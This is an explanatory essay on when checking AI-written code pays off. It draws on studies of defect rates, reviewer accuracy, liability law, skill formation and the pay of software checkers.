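An AI reviewer lowers c, but c still includes the time someone spends looking into its comments. The best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests cost $2.97 per review and found 71.9% of the bugs. At that price alone, it would pay for itself if the loss exceeded about $83. If someone spends half an hour looking into the comments, the break-even loss rises to nearly $1,500.

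The AI reviewer also leaves fewer bugs for a person to find. People and the AI together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in those tests, about ten percentage points more than the AI alone. With p still at 5%, adding a $50 human check pays only when the loss exceeds about $9,800. That threshold depends on the benchmark's mix of bugs, but after any good first check, fewer changes justify paying for a second.

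Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses you count. Suppose an escaped defect would cost $10,000, of which the firm bears a tenth and its customers the rest. If a $50 check saves society $300 on average, it saves the firm only $30. The firm therefore skips the check, even though society would gain from it. Catalini and colleagues warn about firms deploying unverified work for this reason.

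### What makes a defect expensive

The harm from a defect depends more on how people use the code than on who wrote it. A defect in a script that an analyst runs once and deletes can do little harm unless somebody bases a big decision on the result.

Staged release can cut the loss from code that does matter. Suppose the new refund button overpays one refund in 100 by £40. With 50,000 refunds a day, a full release would lose £20,000 on the first day, while a release to 1% of customers would lose £200. If engineers notice the error within a day and roll back the release, they avoid 99% of the loss without anyone reading the code.

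Releasing unchecked code and rolling it back if it fails works only when losses appear quickly and stop once the code is removed. A rollback can't retrieve private messages that a stranger has copied, restore photographs if the new code deleted the only copy, or undo a wrong dose of medicine. Code that others build on is also expensive to leave unchecked because one defect can affect many users. If 1,000 companies use a library, a defect that costs each of them $500 costs $500,000 in total, and the volunteer who maintains the library bears almost none of it.

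Losses can also be very uneven. A defect might cost $500 in 99 cases out of 100 and $500,000 in the other. The average loss is then about $5,500, so the $50 check saves about $165. A manager who thinks only of typical incidents would skip the check. Meta tries to make this sort of judgement from data when it automatically approves low-risk changes.

### How often merged code needs fixing

The 5% in the example is close to what researchers have measured. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days and looked for later ones that fixed them. Among changes from the same period in 2025, 3.7% of those by agents were later fixed, compared with 2.3% of those by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If the example's other numbers stay the same, checking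 an agent's change pays once the loss exceeds about $2,300, and checking a person's change pays once it exceeds about $3,600.

The true chance of a defect before review is probably higher than these rates, which count only defects that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, in changes that had already passed whatever review the project required. On the other hand, agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes, which may reduce the effort of repair, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes.

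In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Agents' lines were about as likely to change as people's, but more of the changes were corrections. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of people's. Xia and Miller estimate that agents' code needed corrections at a 49% higher rate, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines.

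Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed more, relative to people's, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a rise of about 6%. The measure includes changes of every kind, not only corrections, so this isn't direct evidence that review is worthwhile. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, and the six project characteristics examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

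A different worry is that teams merge AI-written code quickly and soon rewrite it. This worry grew out of reports by the analytics company GitClear on churn, the share of lines that programmers revert or update within two weeks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined 648,959 lines from 215 projects and found that agents' code didn't change sooner than human code. It changed later when they gave each pull request equal weight, though the difference was no longer significant when they weighted by line.

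They use an invented project to show why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

The same three researchers later ran 88 different analyses on their data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from agents that people supervise lasted longer than human code more often than chance would explain. Code from Devin, an autonomous agent, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but in only three when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. When they applied Xia and Miller's method to this data, whether agents'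 code needed more corrections depended on how they separated corrections from other changes.

The evidence for disposable code is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that agents' code needs more fixes, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found this using a different method, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Breaches and outages

Rare disasters can make up most of L, but an average fix rate gives no idea of them. Individual cases can show what such disasters are like, if someone has established the cause.

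Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is one of the clearest examples of the risk in leaving code unchecked. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a key to the site's database in the website's code. Publishing such a key is safe if the database has rules about who can read which rows, but Moltbook's had none. According to Fortune (2026), anyone with the key could read and change almost everything, including about 1.5 million bot passwords, tens of thousands of e-mail addresses and private messages. Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Fortune that the app was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch", meaning that AI wrote it from plain-language requests.

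People leave databases open too, so the breach isn't evidence that AI writes worse code. But a tester could have tried the key and seen other people's data within minutes, and the users whose messages were at risk had no say in whether anyone ran that test.

The case against AI is much weaker for the Amazon retail outages that made news in March 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the phrase was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve a tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, so if Amazon is right, the wiki needed checking.

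In November 2026, people also suspected AI of causing outages at Microsoft, Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, connects some of that month's failures to patches for security flaws that AI had found, which is different from AI writing faulty code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's early explanation that a fix it released in July contained a bug that could lock up servers under a certain type of load, and that the bug was in the live system for over three months before causing trouble. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A study that followed the July change for 30 days would have counted it as a success.

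Surveys suggest far more incidents, but their causes are less certain. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders said their organisation had suffered an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging software. Once AI contributes to most changes, almost any incident has some link to it, and the survey doesn't compare these incidents with how often the companies' systems failed before.

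### Slower costs

Reverts and quick fixes are short-term signs of problems, and they stayed flat as output doubled at the company He and colleagues studied. Technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder, takes longer to appear.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on code before and after 302,600 AI-written commits and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of awkward code that may still work correctly. In the latest versions of the projects, 22.7% of the tracked issues were still present. The study covered only AI-written commits, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer problems.

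In one of their examples, from Intel's librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which caused an error when the program ran. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. Standard static analysis tools can spot an undefined name in seconds, so that check is worth running even when the loss it prevents is tiny.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. After adoption, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high. The projects added code several times faster at first, but that gain was gone after two months.

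Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. Once the researchers accounted for each project's size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. More complex projects then grew more slowly. The added complexity can't fully explain why the speed gain vanished, since the researchers estimate that it would take roughly a threefold increase to cancel the gain. They think some developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. All the projects had adopted Cursor by March 2025, so the results come from much weaker agents than today's.

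In the best experiment on the subject, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers took about as long to extend existing code, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. The 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, were split between two stages. The first group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Each member of the second group then received one of the results at random and extended it without AI.

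The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and used one fairly small application. It tested how easily the second group, who were all new to the code, could change it, so it couldn't measure what a team loses when the original author doesn't understand the code either. Borg and colleagues list this "cognitive debt" among the risks that still need study, along with the large amount of code that AI can generate.

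The loss of understanding is hard to fit into the rule because no single change causes it. Suppose the shop merges 200 small changes to its refund code unread. Checking each one would have cost $50 and saved $15, so each decision to skip a check looked right at the time, and together they left the shop $7,000 better off. Then the payment company changes its system and refunds stop. If the outage costs $5,000 an hour and lasts two hours longer because nobody knows how the refund code works, the shop loses $10,000, more than it saved by skipping the checks.

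Leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it. That share is very hard to measure, and people didn't fully understand all the code they shipped before AI either. Still, the figure suggests that this lack of understanding is worth watching for. A team could limit it without reading every change by having one person keep up with the refund code and reviewing a random sample of the rest. The team could also use the sample to check whether its estimate of p is still right, which it can't learn from unchecked code.

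### How liability changes the sum

When a firm bears only a share s of the loss, it checks if

p × d × s × L > c.

In the $10,000 example, the firm bore a tenth of the loss and skipped the check. It would make the check if it bore more than a sixth. Liability law or a contract with a customer can raise that share.

Companies that sell coding agents generally keep their share of any loss from faulty code small. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Treude's finding that the agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for the generated code. That leaves the firm that releases the software and the people who use it to share the loss.

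In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive moves some of the cost of harm from defective software to the firm that makes it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Someone who suffers harm has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. In some cases a court can presume the defect, for example if the maker withholds relevant evidence. The maker can't escape liability through a clause in its terms.

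A firm therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that somebody reviewed the code. It still pays if the defect got through, so the directive gives firms a reason to use checks that find defects rather than approve code without thought.

However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. An app that wipes a family's photographs could fall under it. Purely financial losses don't count, so a customer wrongly denied a refund because of a faulty refund button would have to rely on other law. A leak of private messages falls mainly under data protection law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into its own product is liable for the result.

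The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires some precautions regardless of how their costs compare with their benefits. It covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including many phone apps, but generally not ordinary websites. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72, which leaves very little time for a team that has never read the code involved.

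The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new ones throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the risk of such a fine could make a check worthwhile even if customers would bear all the direct loss.

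Insurance can weaken or strengthen these incentives. A policy that pays out regardless of how well a firm checked its code gives the firm less reason to check, unless the insurer charges careless firms more. An exclusion gives the firm more reason to check, because it leaves the firm to bear the loss. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, while claims over faulty software usually fall under professional or cyber cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Because AI agents draft so many code changes, such a broad exclusion could leave a software firm with little cover.

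A firm that bears more of the loss has reason to pay for more checking, but people don't necessarily have to do it. Neither EU law requires a person to read each change, so a firm could address much of its new risk with better tests, staged releases or AI reviewers. It would pay for human review where a person is likely to find an expensive defect that those methods miss.

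## Whether people who can check are scarce, and what they are paid

Some people are much more likely than others to find the expensive defect that the tests and the AI reviewer missed. Suppose a programmer reviews the pull request for the refund button, 200 lines that an agent wrote. They first have to work out what the lines do, which is slower than reading prose because the effect of one line often depends on another in a different file. They also need facts that the pull request doesn't contain, such as the six-week wait for sofas, and have to imagine failures that the code doesn't suggest, such as a double click on the button.

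According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Code Faster Today … Fail Faster Tomorrow?* (2026), experienced engineers ask what a change depends on, what happens when it joins the rest of the system and how it might fail. Less experienced developers are more likely to ask only whether it compiles, the tests pass and the feature seems to work. The society was promoting its own certificate for junior engineers and gave no data for this contrast. Still, machines can now answer the less experienced developers' questions almost unaided, so a reviewer who asks nothing else adds little.

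Reviewers say they rely more on their own reasoning when a change was written by AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. For an AI-written change, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough evidence to approve it, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They also trusted test coverage less for AI-written changes, and 43.9% said they would block one if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written change. But people don't always do what they report in surveys, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals grew much faster than substantive reviews.

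### How many defects reviewers find

In two experiments, reviewers found about half of the defects. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes the larger one, in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short Java files. The researchers had planted two defects without telling the participants. Twenty-six participants found both, 50 found one and 30 found neither, so on average they found 48% of the defects. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the unaided reviewers found a median of 50% and took an average of 42 minutes per review.

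Experience made little difference. Tufano's team found that reviewers with more years of programming were slightly more confident in their reviews but no more likely to find a planted defect. In the five-file experiment, experience as a developer, with Java or with code review had no significant effect.

The five-file experiment also allows a rough test of whether some people are better at reviewing than others. If they are, those who found one defect should have been more likely to find the other. Of the 52 people who found the first defect, 50% also found the second, compared with 44% of the 54 who missed the first. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, although two defects are too few to rule out real differences between people.

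Both experiments left out what an experienced colleague would know best, which is the system they work on. Tufano's team chose programs that any experienced developer could follow, and the other researchers wrote code that belonged to no existing project. In Chen and Stratton's data, by contrast, most reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If experience helps mainly through knowledge of a particular system, the two experiments couldn't have detected the benefit.

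Reviewers' attention also fades as they work through files. In one planted defect, the documentation promised 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. Among participants, 61% found this defect when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the other defect, a missing "break" command, which is a common mistake in Java, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be chance.

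Reviewers and static analysis tools can both recognise a missing break from the pattern of the code. To find the discount defect, a reviewer has to compare the code with the documentation. Fading attention may therefore do the most harm to checks that depend on understanding. About three-quarters of the participants didn't think the order of the files had affected them, so reviewers probably can't be relied on to notice when their attention fades.

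Older guidance sets limits on review. *A Developer Does a Little Code Review* suggests that reviewers can concentrate usefully for 60 to 90 minutes. An industry case study published by CM Crossroads recommends keeping changes to 200 lines, or 400 at most, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. The case study is weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody knows how many defects a real change contains. Long changes may also have fewer defects per line because much of their code is repetitive.

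At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request had 61 changed lines, well within the size limit. The average developer there opened about 44 pull requests a month. If all of them had been the median size, a colleague could have read a month's worth in about five and a half hours, or four to six sessions. The actual time must be longer, because some pull requests are very long and careful reading is slower than the maximum speed. But reading a colleague's changes doesn't look impossible for a programmer whose agents now write much of the code.

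### Judging code that a machine wrote

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three language models was simpler and more repetitive than human code, with fewer maintainability problems but more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Those models are now old, but if the pattern still holds, reviewers lose a useful warning sign, because confused programmers often write messy code, whereas a model can write tidy code that contains a vulnerability.

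Other things being equal, simpler code should be easier to judge. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision. More of them accepted a wrong revision when the code was complex. Whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the revision made no detectable difference.

Explanations can also affect people's judgement. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments influenced how much of an AI's code people used, whatever their level of expertise. In the Selenium task, a mistaken explanation misled AI reviewers too.

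People spend longer on code they believe an AI wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled passages, yet their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough search. The researchers didn't measure how many defects the participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

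None of these studies compared the share of defects people find in real AI-written code with the share they find in human-written code. Borg and colleagues found that developers could extend AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code, which is some reason to think it isn't much harder to follow.

But a reviewer may get less help from the person who submits the code. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 students, researchers and professional developers two programming tasks each, one with AI and one without. The median participant completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but the median score on questions about their own code was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. That loss is modest, but participants had worked on the code for no more than 75 minutes. A programmer who has supervised five agents all day may know much less about any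 one change.

### Learning to check when AI writes the code

People have usually learned to check code by writing it and making mistakes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI interferes with this, a randomised trial of 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked.

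Everyone then took a quiz without AI, covering debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups.

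| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

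The people who kept asking the assistant to do the checking scored lowest. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

The trial measured less than an hour of learning, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. Someone who expects to maintain the code for a year has more reason to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, because using them takes less thought than composing questions for a chat assistant.

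More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the result isn't only about beginners. But the study tested people learning a new skill, so it doesn't show whether programmers lose debugging skills they already have. A 2025 study of experienced endoscopists in Poland suggests that existing skills may decline. Budzyń and colleagues found that the share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI, though other changes at the clinics could have contributed. A comparable test for programmers would give them debugging tasks without AI before and after a year of working with agents.

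AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of learning experiments, describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation, a large gain. In another trial, with about a thousand high-school students, a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. The results may differ because of who did the practising, the learner or the AI, though the trials also differed in subject and participants.

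The design of the tool matters as well. Learners who used a purpose-built tutoring system, *AI Cosmos* (2026), gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used a plain assistant, though the uncertainty range ran from 0.10 to 1.05. The researchers measured the gain immediately, so it may not have lasted.

An AI system could teach code review by planting a defect in each of 100 practice changes and marking a trainee's answers within seconds. If one real change in 20 contains a defect, a trainee who reads 100 real changes will see about five defective ones, and may not learn for months about any they missed. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) recommends synthetic practice of this kind, along with supervised apprenticeships in verification. Practice with planted defects would teach trainees to read code and imagine how it could fail, but they would still have to learn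 facts about the business, such as what it sells, from colleagues and customers.

### Who gets the practice

Experienced programmers may already gain more from AI than beginners. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million GitHub commits. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' functions. That level of use was associated with 6.2% more commits among experienced developers but no significant change among early-career ones. Yet newcomers used AI for more of their code, 37% compared with 27% for the most experienced.

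The researchers suggest that one reason may be that experienced developers spot mistakes in the AI's output faster. But they counted commits and didn't measure quality, and their data end before coding agents became common. Several earlier experiments, including ones that Shen and Tamkin cite, found that less experienced programmers gained more, so it is unclear whether AI widens or narrows the gap between experienced and less experienced programmers.

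Even if beginners gain from AI, firms may have less reason to hire them. Beginners used to offset part of the cost of their training by doing simple work, such as adding a button, while a senior colleague corrected their mistakes. If an agent does that work for a few dollars, the firm bears more of that cost, and a rival can hire the beginners once they are trained. Each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere, but somebody has to train them. Beginners could accept lower pay in exchange for training, but many can't afford to.

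Wu, who co-developed the measurability-gap theory, reported on a slide that early-career hiring in AI-exposed occupations had seen a 16% relative fall. The slide gave no source, but the number matches a finding about employment, not hiring, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. The paper used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones, since late 2022. Among software developers of that age, employment was nearly 20% below its peak by mid-2025. Older workers in exposed occupations did much better.

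AI isn't the only possible cause. American interest rates rose from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive to pay developers to build products that might not earn money for years. From 2022 to 2025, American tax rules made firms spread the deduction for software development over several years. Many technology companies had also hired too fast during the pandemic. Meta had nearly doubled its workforce in under three years when it announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

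Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's workers equally. Their method can't fully remove a shock that leads firms to cut beginners first, which firms often do when money is tight because beginners take longer to earn back what they cost. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but how much is uncertain. These figures predate the surge in agent-written pull requests in 2026.

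Having fewer beginners today would take years to cause a shortage of experienced checkers. Someone who would have started work in 2024 might have become a senior developer around 2030, and today's senior developers learned their trade before agents existed. Fewer students are also enrolling in computer and information sciences. By spring 2025, enrolment had fallen by 8.4% at American four-year institutions and by 11.2% at two-year ones, according to figures cited by the IEEE Computer Society. That could worsen a later shortage, unless agents reduce the number of people needed by even more.

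Evidence of a current shortage would have to come from employers, such as how long jobs involving review or testing stay open and whether employers have to raise their offers to fill them. Counting advertisements that mention these tasks wouldn't reveal a shortage, since both have long been ordinary parts of a developer's job. The IEEE Computer Society cites a prediction by the consultancy Forrester that hiring a senior developer will take twice as long, but this doesn't show that employers are struggling to find them now.

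### What checkers earn

Software companies have employed professional checkers for decades and usually paid them less than developers. The table shows US median annual pay in May 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Median pay |
|---|---|
| Software developers | $133,080 |
| Information security analysts | $124,910 |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | $102,610 |
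| Computer programmers | $98,670 |

The typical tester earned 23% less than the typical developer, even though few companies would release a product without testing it. One likely reason is that testers are easier to find, since people without a computing degree have often entered the industry through testing.

However, testers earned about 4% more than computer programmers (last row), who in these statistics mainly write code to someone else's design. Software developers also decide what to build and how. The large pay gap is therefore between planning software and carrying out the plan, and a checker who decides whether a design is sound does some of the developer's better-paid work.

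These medians are not adjusted for differences in education, location and industry between the occupations. They also don't show what the most valuable checkers earn, because the bureau counts senior developers who review code as developers and has no category for formal-methods engineers, who specialise in proofs about software. Security analysts earned only 6% less than developers, but many of them monitor networks and respond to attacks, and never review code.

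No study isolates a wage premium for checking AI-written code. Senior developers may earn more because they check well, but they also design systems, lead teams and know their employer's business. To separate these effects on pay, researchers would need to measure checking skill independently, for example by the share of planted defects each person finds. Researchers could then compare the pay of people with the same experience and similar jobs but different scores, ideally before and after their employers adopted agents.

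The payroll study offers only indirect evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay had changed much less than employment, and that pay changes differed little between age groups or between more and less exposed occupations. If experienced people in exposed jobs were becoming much more valuable to employers by 2025, their pay didn't yet reflect it.

### What would create a premium

When software gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, and every extra change needs some checking. That raises the demand for checkers, but AI agents also free up programmers who could do that work.

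Suppose the programmers in a town build 100 features like the refund button each month. Each feature takes eight hours to write and one hour to check, so the work takes 900 hours. Agents then cut the writing to ten minutes of a person's time per feature, and customers order three times as many features because the price falls. The 300 features take 50 hours to write and 300 hours to check. Demand for checking has tripled, but the total work has fallen to 350 hours, which leaves the programmers with 550 hours to spare.

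If all of them can check well, they will compete for work and push pay down. If only one in five can, the town has 180 hours of good checking but needs 300, so those people can ask for more. But if an AI reviewer halves the time each check takes, the town needs only 150 hours and the shortage disappears, unless the lower cost brings in many more orders. The extra pay therefore depends more on how many former code writers can learn to check code, and how fast, than on how much code agents write.

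The experiments suggest that many programmers can already find about as many defects in small, self-contained code as their more experienced colleagues can. But newcomers to a large system may need months to learn how it works. That is long enough to delay a project, though much shorter than the years it takes to train a surgeon.

Knowledge of one company's system also gives a person less bargaining power than a skill that any employer can use. Suppose a reviewer who understands the shop's payment code is worth $190,000 a year to the shop, but other employers would offer only $130,000. The shop has to pay a little over $130,000 to keep the reviewer, and anything more depends on bargaining. A specialist in finding security holes can do similar work for many companies and can use one offer to raise another. Security skills are therefore more likely to earn a premium than knowledge of a refund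 system, even if the shop depends on both.

AI could also change how much expertise the remaining work requires. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) found that when earlier automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, wages rose and employment fell, because the remaining job was harder and fewer people could do it. Removing the expert tasks opened the job to more people, so wages fell and employment rose. For example, accounting clerks' remaining work became more expert once computers did the routine calculations, while inventory clerks' work became less expert.

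In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the same economists apply the idea to AI. It has two opposing implications for software. When agents write the routine code, people are left with the harder job of judging a whole system, which should raise the pay of a smaller group. But agents also do some of the most expert work in the field, such as proving that a library can't crash. If the only task left on the refund button is to test it on an order for a late sofa, the support manager can do that instead of a highly paid engineer.

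For ordinary business software, the second outcome seems more likely as AI reviewers improve. The first is more plausible for operating systems, payment networks and security, where few people understand the whole system and a mistake can be extremely expensive. Both are guesses, since the historical evidence comes from other technologies and doesn't cover checking.

Checking agents' work might also become a separate occupation. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new kinds of work pay more because they require expertise that is novel and scarce. This pay advantage could fade as courses appear and more people learn the job. It would fade faster if reviewers' corrections helped train future AI reviewers, as Catalini and colleagues expect.

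Employers also need a way to recognise good checkers before they will pay more for them. Years of experience didn't predict who found the planted defects, and a certificate like the IEEE Computer Society's covers general knowledge of software engineering. An employer could instead give candidates a code change with several planted defects, count the defects they find and the false alarms they raise, and base pay on the results. But if such tests became common, candidates would practise for them, and some of the scarcity would disappear.
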